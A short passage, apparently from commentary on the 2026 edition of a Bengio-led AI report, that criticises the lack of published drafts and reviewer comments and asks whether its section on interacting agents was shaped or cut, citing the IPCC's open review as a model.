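None of the six co-authors appears to have said publicly what they contributed to the 2026 edition or what changes they asked its writers to make. In his foreword, Bengio says the edition adds new forecasts and scenarios and narrows its scope, but he doesn't mention interacting agents.

The organisers don't appear to have published the drafts or the reviewers' comments either, and Bengio and colleagues don't record who suggested what. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also reviews research for governments, publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. With similar records for section 2.2.1, readers could check whether the first draft included the passages on interacting agents, and whether anyone asked for collusion experiments, a separate section or a line in the executive summary.
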